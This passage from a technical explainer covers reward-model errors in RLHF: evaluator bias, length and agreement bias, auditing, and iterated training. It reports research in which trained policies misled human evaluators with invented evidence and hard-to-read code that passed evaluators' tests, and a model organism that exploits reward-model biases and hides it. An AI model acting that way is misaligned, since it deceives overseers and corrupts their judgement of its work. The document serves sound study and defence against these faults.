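Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. A policy can also learn to write wrong answers that evaluators fail to recognise as wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models trained on flipped labels.)

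In the first task, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a policy wrote computer programs and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This reward was designed to resemble the checks made by evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests of their own on each program.

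For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which policy had written them. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and access to the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. The last column below counts only questions that both policies got wrong.

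| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. The evaluators tried at least as hard, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on programs written after training. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often.

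After training, the policy's arguments contained fewer contradictions and more believable invented evidence. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained policy's passed 58%, but only the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for that paper's question-answering experiment. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the policy saw at most the first few hundred during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could only reward arguments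 that sounded right. In their reproduction, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

A repeat of the Chatbot Arena version used the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. With the stories shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so shortening the stories doesn't fully explain the original result.

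The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many training systems cut off long inputs. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. This is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

The critics re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. A policy can become more accurate and still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong, so nobody knows how using the full story would change how often evaluators accept wrong answers. The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but doubted this explained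 most of the effect. Wen and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't check the facts, but weak evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

### Preference for length

Length differs from agreement because it varies continuously, and because a longer answer is often better. Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, annotators choose the longer one 52.5% of the time. The reward gap is then 0.1 per 100 words. If the starting policy's answers have an average length of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and their lengths are roughly normal, the exponential formula raises the average by

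reward per word × variance of length / β = 0.001 × 10,000 / 0.05 = 200 words

The answers grow from 300 words to 500 without getting better. If the standard deviation of the policy's answer lengths were half as large, the answers would grow by only 50 words, because the increase is proportional to the variance.

Those figures are hypothetical, but researchers have measured growth in length. Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries doubled in length during reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes led a policy to write longer, worse answers. Neither result shows how much of the reward for length came from annotators, because a reward model can also learn to overvalue length by itself if the long answers in its training data happened to be better.

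*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes much of the problem to annotators who lack the time or knowledge to judge what matters, and so favor length and agreement over factual accuracy. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to reflect what they really value. In its tests, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. To make the adjustment, the developer has to find out separately where annotators are unreliable.

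### Annotators under strain

Annotators' working conditions might also bias their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that people who work for long periods under stress, or who read distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Annotators at the same company often share schedules and material, so their preferences might all shift in the same direction.

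In one of the paper's examples, strain affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer in those cases. This raises the overall share of judgements favouring the supportive answer by 3 points. If that share was 50%, it becomes 53%, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.05, this gap raises the rate at which the model gives supportive answers from 10% to 55%.

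The example also shows why such a lean could be hard to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, their judgements contain only as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, so a 3-point lean would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The correlation doesn't increase the lean, which would remain even if every judgement were independent.

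All of these numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't measured an effect of strain on anyone's preference judgements, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose a pilot study that counts signs of emotional validation in Tulu 3 8B's responses at three stages of training. The pilot would test whether the counts are reliable, relate to each other as predicted, and differ between kinds of prompt and stages of training. It couldn't show that strain caused any differences, because it includes no data on annotators' working conditions, and GPT-4o, not people, provided preference ratings for the model's training.

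A company with its own annotators could test the idea directly. It could randomly assign similar pairs of answers to the first and last hours of a shift, or to annotators who have and haven't just read distressing prompts, then compare how often they choose the more supportive answer. Without random assignment, emotional prompts might cluster at certain times, and their effect could be mistaken for a change in the annotators.

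### Two groups behind one reward

Some leans in the judgements reflect what most annotators want and aren't errors, but optimising against the reward model can exaggerate them. Suppose 60% of annotators want short answers, 40% want long ones, and each annotator chooses the length they want 95% of the time. Short answers win 59% of the comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.36. A policy that started with equal numbers of short and long answers and was optimised with β = 0.05 would write short ones 99.9% of the time.

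Combining groups can also produce a ranking that neither group holds. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to both alternatives, but if they compare each pair equally often, the reward model gives B the highest score because B wins the most comparisons overall. It always beats C and loses only narrowly to A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning follows this rule, known as the Borda count, when the data lack information that affects people's choices. B may be a sensible compromise, but it results from the training method rather than a decision by the developer.

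Splitting the results by annotator can reveal groups with opposite preferences. If each person judges 50 pairs of long and short answers and is equally likely to choose either, the share of long answers they choose will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so nearly everyone will fall between 36% and 64%. In the example with 95% preferences, most people would instead be close to 5% or 95%. Repeating some pairs helps to distinguish firm preferences from inconsistent judgements. Splitting by annotator can also expose a careless individual or a team that misread its instructions, but it can't detect a bias that every annotator shares.

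Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that the choice between outputs depends on information the model doesn't have. Serving both the majority and the minority still requires finding out what a particular user wants. Relabelling wouldn't help, because none of the labels are wrong, and a majority vote would hide the minority's preferences.

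### Matched pairs

The best way to measure a suspected bias is to compare outputs that differ in one feature. To test for a length bias, a developer can lengthen an answer by repeating what it already says. To test for a formatting bias, they can present the same words as a paragraph and as a list. If annotators have no bias, they should choose each version half the time. Reliably detecting a 55% preference takes about 800 judgements, and a 53% preference about 2,200.

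The reward model can score the same pairs with very little compute. Dividing the average gap between its scores by β gives the change in log-odds that optimisation would produce if nothing else differed. Comparing the gap with the annotators' preferences shows where an error came from. If the average gap is 0.5 but annotators are evenly split, the error arose in training, and more careful annotators won't fix it.

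Testing for a bias towards agreement requires a different comparison, because changing an answer from agreeing with the user to correcting them also changes whether it is true. The developer can instead keep both answers the same and change the user's belief. In one of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, for example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise.

| User's belief | Score for "yes" answer | Score for "no" answer | Yes minus no |
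|---|---|---|---|
| It can | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| It can't | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

In this made-up example, the correct answer scores higher both times, so a simple accuracy test would show no problem. But changing the user's belief moves the gap between the scores by 0.8, so agreement adds 0.4 to the score of whichever answer matches the belief. The answers' length and tone are the same in both rows, so they can't explain the change. This avoids the main weakness in Shapira and colleagues' measurement.

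Matched pairs test only the features someone thought to test. They can also mislead if the edit makes the answer sound unnatural. For example, annotators may reject a lengthened answer because it repeats itself rather than because it is longer.

### Relabelling by people who can check

Expert relabelling can find errors that nobody predicted, but the experts need more time and better information than the original annotators, or they will repeat the same mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example. The only way to tell whether an answer is well sourced or just looks that way is to look up the citations, which annotators don't ordinarily do when giving preferences. Experts who only reread the answers would miss the invented sources too.

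Wen and colleagues' false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that annotators accept, is a useful measure to track. Experts first identify wrong outputs from the policy before and after training, and ordinary annotators then judge them under their usual conditions. With 200 wrong outputs from each policy, a rise from 41% to 65% would be a difference of about five standard errors. If annotators accept more wrong outputs after training, a higher approval rate no longer shows that the policy has improved.

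Experts can't detect errors that they share with the annotators. A doctor can catch a wrong dose that most people would miss, but may be just as biased towards confident prose. Experts may also reverse a judgement because their taste differs from the annotator's, so they should record a reason for each reversal, such as a factual mistake or an ignored instruction. A reversal is good evidence of an error only if others can check the reason.

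### Auditing the highest-scoring outputs

Optimisation moves a policy towards outputs with high scores, so a random sample can miss what it will learn. A developer can score many outputs from the starting policy and compare the top 1% for each prompt with the rest. If 10% of all the outputs agree with a mistaken user but 25% of the top 1% do, then best-of-100 sampling will raise agreement to roughly 25%. Shapira and colleagues give the exact version of this calculation for a sample of n:

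change in the rate = n × covariance of (behaviour, Uⁿ⁻¹)

U is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than the given output. The calculation works for any feature the developer can count, such as lists, apologies or citations, and needs no new preference judgements.

People should also read some of the outputs without a list of features to look for, and describe what the outputs have in common before seeing the scores. This can reveal new kinds of fault, but it doesn't show whether the annotators or the reward model caused them. Convincing mistakes can also fool readers, so experts who can check the facts should read some of the sample. During reinforcement learning, the developer needs to repeat the audit on saved copies of the policy.

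Developers can practise finding faults on a model whose fault is already known. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides one that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. But a method that finds a planted fault may not find faults that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing scores 50%, but it did little better than guessing on the programming policy they had trained themselves.

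## Collecting new judgements over repeated rounds

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the outputs that people have judged. In iterated training, developers collect judgements of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, optimise the policy again, and repeat. This corrects errors caused by missing data, but not systematic errors in the judgements, because new labels from the same kind of annotator will have the same biases.

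### How a round works

Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two outputs for each of a set of prompts.
2. Annotators choose the better output in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer picks a policy to start from and optimises it against the new reward model.
5. The optimised policy writes the outputs for the next round.

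The earlier example of a reward model that overrates one output in 1,000 shows why new judgements should help. Only about two of 1,000 pairs from the starting policy include a bad output, so the labels contain almost no information about it. Optimisation with β at 0.2 raises the bad output's share to 7%, so in the next round more than 100 of 1,000 pairs contain a bad output and a better one. Annotators reject the bad one, and the next reward model learns to give it a low score.

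New judgements are much less useful if the policy is optimised too much between rounds. With β at 0.05, the policy writes the bad output 99.5% of the time, so nearly every pair contains two bad outputs. Choosing between them doesn't show that both are worse than an ordinary output, and only about 10 pairs in 1,000 contain one of each. A developer can avoid the problem by pairing some of the new policy's outputs with outputs from an earlier policy.

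### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues, who ran the 2022 gold-reward experiment, also worked out what their formula for a single round of reinforcement learning implies for several. Let d again be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One round gains d × (α − β × log d) in gold reward, where β is the formula's coefficient and not the KL penalty. If the developer splits the same distance into k rounds of d/k each, the gains add up to

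d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra rounds therefore add β × d × log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. KL divergences don't generally add up this way. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their training runs, in which KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

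With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.3, and a total distance of 10, the prediction is as follows.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.59 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 9.33 |

A single round peaks at a distance of 10.3, so optimising the first reward model for longer would gain almost nothing. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.08 but needs more labels than the last doubling. Going from one round to two takes one more batch, while going from four to eight takes four more.

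The formula must eventually fail as rounds are added, since log k grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when each round covers too short a distance, but they don't know how short that is. If gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' scaling law implies that no policy at a distance of 10 (100 nats) can gain more than √200, or 14.1. The formula exceeds that at about 40 rounds, so it must fail by then.

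More rounds also don't change the effect of selection on noise, because that effect is part of α. In the earlier example where errors varied as much as quality, half of any rise in proxy reward was error. If the second round's reward model learns from equally noisy labels and is no more accurate, half of that round's rise will be error too. The developer can reduce that share by making the reward model more accurate, for example by training it on the labels from every round. The formula omits this benefit because it holds the coefficients constant.

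### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a simulation to test collecting new judgements over repeated rounds. It traces the method to Anthropic researchers, who used it in 2022 because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring outputs.

The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled a pair of responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection for this kind of simulation. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps and scored it every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it hadn't seen. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

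The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so moving 200 nats from the starting policy reduced the reward by 0.02. The policy could therefore easily reach outputs that the reward model overrated. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under all settings.

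Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round | All rounds pooled |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average or lowest score across rounds; one model with averaged parameters | Latest model, trained on pooled data |
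| Starting policy | The original policy; the last trained policy; a mixture of the last policy and the one it started from | The original policy |

Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. The researchers didn't test 4,000 comparisons drawn entirely from the original policy, so part of the advantage may come from simply having more data. The version that used only the latest round is better evidence that comparing new outputs helps, because it did much better in round four than in round one with the same number of comparisons.

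Sampling from all the rounds was slightly better than using only the latest one. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample helped a little between 100 and 250 nats, but not enough to match pooling.

For the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters across rounds was no better than using the latest model. This may be because the older models were not trained on the newer outputs, so averaging them in brought back some of their errors. With 160-million-parameter models, both the average and the lowest score improved greatly and came close to pooling by round four.

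Continuing from the last trained policy was the worst way to start a new round. Those policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had less to select from. Mixing the last policy's parameters with those of the policy it had started from produced steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable, although it discards the previous round's policy training and limits how far the policy can improve.

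This doesn't necessarily contradict the k-round formula, which describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. The formula assumes that each round covers only a short distance, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps every time, well past the point where gold reward began to fall. Their results are evidence against continuing from an overoptimised policy, but they don't show whether continuing would work if the developer stopped each round early.

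The repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, the developer would reach a reward model that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of the policy it produced. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges quickly to such a point, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only limited changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.0001. If the first output's score rises from 0.001 below the second's to 0.001 above it, the best policy goes from almost never writing the first output to almost always writing it.

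### Comparing reward distributions with MMD

Average rewards can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the distributions of proxy and gold rewards.

They first rescale each set of rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that two reward models differing only in their units count as equal. They then measure how close any two rewards a and b are with a function such as

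k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2)

which is 1 for equal rewards and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

average k between two proxy rewards + average k between two gold rewards − 2 × average k between a proxy and a gold reward

If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the squared MMD is 0. Suppose the gold model scores half of the outputs 1 and half −1, while the proxy scores a quarter of them 1.73 and the rest −0.58. Both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, but the squared MMD is 0.12 because the proxy gives much higher scores to a smaller group.

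In every round of the experiment, the MMD fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, and this happened fastest in the first round. A likely explanation is that a restarted policy begins some distance from the outputs in the latest comparisons, moves towards them as it trains, and then moves past them. A developer can therefore treat a rising MMD as a sign that the policy has left the region the labels cover, if they have a trusted reward to compare with.

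A low MMD doesn't show that the two models agree about individual outputs. If the gold model gives 1 to half the outputs and −1 to the rest, and the proxy reverses every score, the distributions are identical and the MMD is 0. The results also show that MMD isn't a substitute for gold reward. Training on only the latest comparisons produced a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but pooling produced the better policy. Developers should also report the correlation between the two models' scores.

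### Repeated rounds with wrong labels

Wolf and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and don't report adding any errors. Their experiment shows that new comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes on new outputs, but it doesn't show how well this works with noisy labels.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) added labelling errors in every round. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three rounds of DPO on 12,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a 13-billion-parameter gold model chose between them, and they reversed some of the labels at random. With 10% of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO did best after the second round and got worse in the third.

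Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that build up because each round measures the policy's drift from the last round's policy instead of the original one. The decline alone doesn't prove that reversed labels were the cause, because policies can overoptimise with clean labels too. Fu and Xue instead measure drift from a weighted mixture of all the policies so far. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, the policy trained this way beat the policy from before preference training 68.4% of the time. When they removed the term that kept the weights spread out, the mixture collapsed onto a single policy and the win rate was 63.0%. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that a policy trained on a flawed reward is a poor starting point, but it comes from one small study without human judges.

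Systematic errors build up faster over repeated rounds than random ones. If four rounds each add an independent random error of the same size, the errors partly cancel and their total is typically twice the size of one, whereas four equal systematic errors in the same direction add up to four times one. With the annotators described earlier, who choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, one round with a KL penalty of 0.05 raises the policy's rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 10% to 86%. A second round gives 86% again if the developer restarts from the original policy. If the developer continues from the trained policy and measures the penalty from there, the odds of agreeing rise by another factor of 55, and the rate reaches 99.7%.

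New rounds can reduce a bias that came from the mix of outputs people saw, but they may also slow improvement in the quality of the policy's responses. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found both effects over five rounds, with later rounds suppressing a bias that earlier ones had amplified.

When comparisons are very unreliable, it may be better to use them more cautiously. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a method that keeps a set of example answers and uses comparisons only to decide whether to replace an example with one written by the model. It then trains a new policy from scratch on the revised examples. The method did better than DPO both with simulated supervisors and with people short of time. A wrong comparison can still put a worse answer into the dataset, but the policy only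 imitates that answer and isn't trained to maximise a score. Retraining from scratch also avoids carrying over the previous policy's faults.

With fresh human labels, errors due to missing data shrink over the first few rounds, at least in simulation. Random label errors should also shrink if the developer pools the data. Errors that annotators share persist, and they grow if each round continues from the last.

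### Labels that the model supplies

Human labels are expensive, so some developers have the policy or the reward model judge the new outputs. In self-rewarding training (Yuan et al., 2024), a language model improves both its responses and its judgement of them through repeated rounds of DPO. Developers can likewise train a reward model on its own scores.

In both cases, nobody outside the loop judges which output is better. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores one output 0.5 above another, which means it is 62% confident that the first is better. If the developer turns that score into a label and trains on it, the gap will widen. A gap of 2 would mean 88% confidence in the same mistake. Self-labelling can still correct isolated mistakes, because correct labels on similar outputs may outweigh a wrong one, but it can't correct the reward model when it is wrong about a whole kind of output.

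#### Reusing old human labels

Wang and colleagues, who used ten reward models to find mislabelled dialogues, also developed MetaRM, a method that combines old human comparisons with new, unlabelled outputs. At each step, it temporarily changes the reward model's parameters to move the new outputs' scores further apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old comparisons with the changed parameters and uses the result to update the original parameters. This gives more influence to old comparisons that also help to separate the new outputs.

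The table shows how often people preferred the trained policy's output to the output of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

| Round | Harmlessness dialogues | Helpfulness dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Performance improved substantially over the first three or four rounds, and GPT-4's judgements peaked in the same rounds as people's. In the helpfulness dialogues, the share of outright losses fell to 2% by round three, then rose to 12% in round four. The reward was still rising during that fourth round, so a developer who watched only the reward would have continued training.

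MetaRM doesn't use the model's scores as labels, so people still decide the direction of each preference. But it rewards larger score gaps between new outputs whether or not one is better, and it retains any systematic error in the old comparisons.

#### Learning from the reward model's own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and introduces SAVE, a method that trains the reward model on its own scores. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The reward model scores them, and an added output layer estimates the average score for that prompt. Responses that score well above the estimate count as good, and those well below it count as bad. SAVE ignores responses near the estimate, though it becomes less strict as training goes on. It then raises the scores of the good responses, lowers those of the bad ones, and trains the policy on the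 updated scores.

The table shows the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, and its accuracy on PPE's human votes, which is one of the six.

| Reward model | Six-benchmark average | Human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before SAVE | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| SAVE with a Qwen2.5-3B policy | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| SAVE with a Qwen3-4B policy | 77.3 | 68.6 |

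The average rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but accuracy on human votes barely changed with one policy and fell by 0.9 points with the other. The reward model may have become more consistent, or better at questions with right answers, without learning more about what people prefer. Holding the policy fixed still gave averages of 76.4 and 76.5, so part of the improvement didn't depend on changes in the policy's outputs.

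The method's results also depend on how it separates good responses from bad. When the researchers replaced the learned estimate with the group's actual average score, the benchmark average fell to about 69. In another test, they trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group, and the average stayed near 76. They suggest this forces the reward model to separate equally good responses, so it learns superficial differences.

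SAVE improved the policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, the Qwen3-4B policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% with the original reward model to 54.2% with the improved one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

They also give a theoretical argument for using the policy's current outputs. Under certain conditions, optimising the policy leads it to produce outputs on which the reward model's training loss is high, which gives the reward model difficult examples to learn from. But that loss measures agreement with labels the reward model made itself, so the argument is no reason to expect those labels to be right.

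#### Correcting labels with the model's predictions

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that score each step of a solution. After each training stage, the reward model rescores its training data and revises the labels that its scores strongly contradict. The justification is that when few labels are wrong, a strong contradiction is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a wrong prediction.

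Replacing the labels that a model confidently contradicts improves the data only if the model's confident mistakes are rarer than the label errors. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and the model is confidently right on 60% of steps and confidently wrong on 1%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model will confidently contradict a wrong label on 3% of steps and a correct label on about 1%, so three quarters of the revisions will be improvements. If the model is confidently wrong on 5% of steps, more than 60% of the revisions will replace a correct label. Repeating the process makes this worse, because the next model is trained on the wrong labels introduced by the last round.

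Self-labelling therefore tends to reduce isolated errors but preserve or strengthen errors that follow a pattern. The published gains are real but mostly small or short-lived, and the clearest evidence from human evaluation comes from MetaRM, which kept human labels. A few hundred new human judgements per round would show which kind of error a system has.

### When users' judgements change

The system's outputs may also change how people judge. A user who gets long answers every day might start to see short ones as careless, and a user the system always agrees with might become less tolerant of correction. This differs from the sycophancy described earlier, where training exploits a preference people already have.

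A simple model shows how such changes could build up. Suppose the original policy agrees with 10% of mistaken users, and the reward gap in favour of agreeing is 0.05 plus an amount proportional to how often the latest policy agrees. Each round, the developer restarts from the original policy, uses only the latest judgements, and sets the KL penalty to 0.05.

| Gap added if the policy always agreed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
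|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 34% | 37% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 72% | 96% | 99% |

If users' judgements respond weakly to what they see, the rate settles at about 40%, but if they respond three times as strongly, the policy ends up agreeing with almost everyone. Restarting from the original policy doesn't prevent this, because the users' standards have changed. Pooling old comparisons with new ones would slow the process, since people made the old judgements before their standards shifted.

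These numbers are invented, and direct evidence from preference training is hard to find. Wolf and colleagues' simulation can't test the idea, because a gold model gives the same output the same score in every round. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but this doesn't test the idea either, because the evaluators were judging different answers and hadn't necessarily changed their standards. We don't know whether errors of this kind shrink, persist or grow in practice.

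A developer could test whether using the system changes people's judgements by having people judge the same pairs in every round. If regular users increasingly choose the longer answer in these pairs while newcomers don't, exposure to the system is a likely cause. Assigning people at random to use different versions of the policy would be a stronger test. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of choices that go to the longer answer takes about 1,600 judgements in each round, twice as many as testing a single round against 50%.

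### What to record and when to stop

The new judgements are most useful if the developer tests the old reward model on them before training a new one. Suppose the old model was 72% accurate on held-out pairs from its own round but is only 60% accurate on 1,000 pairs from the new policy. Annotators agree with each other on 65% of the new pairs, so the ceiling on accuracy is between 65% and 77%. The old model is below that range, so retraining should help. If it had scored 70%, it might already be at the ceiling, and another batch of pairs with one label each might add little.

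Each round's record should include:

- every comparison, with the annotator, the date and the policies that wrote the outputs, so that the developer can later drop or reweight part of the data
- annotators' agreement with each other, since outputs may become harder to tell apart as the policy improves
- the old and new reward models' accuracy on the new policy's pairs
- the KL divergence from the original policy, average length, and rates of any suspect behaviour
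- careful expert judgements on a random sample of the new outputs
- annotators' choices on the fixed set of pairs.

To decide whether to stop, developers should have people compare the new policy directly with the best earlier one. If the new policy wins 52% of 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 55%. A developer who had decided beforehand to pay for another round only if the new policy won at least 56% of the time would stop there. If the new policy loses, the developer should keep the earlier one and not start the next round from the new one.

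The best number of rounds varies by project. Gains flattened after three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, peaked after three or four with MetaRM, and peaked after two in Fu and Xue's noisy DPO runs.

Sometimes the developer should stop collecting one kind of label even though the win rate is still rising. If annotators approve of more outputs each round while experts find no improvement in accuracy, further rounds will train the policy on the annotators' mistakes. The money would be better spent on giving annotators more time, access to sources or clearer instructions, and on relabelling some old pairs under the new conditions.
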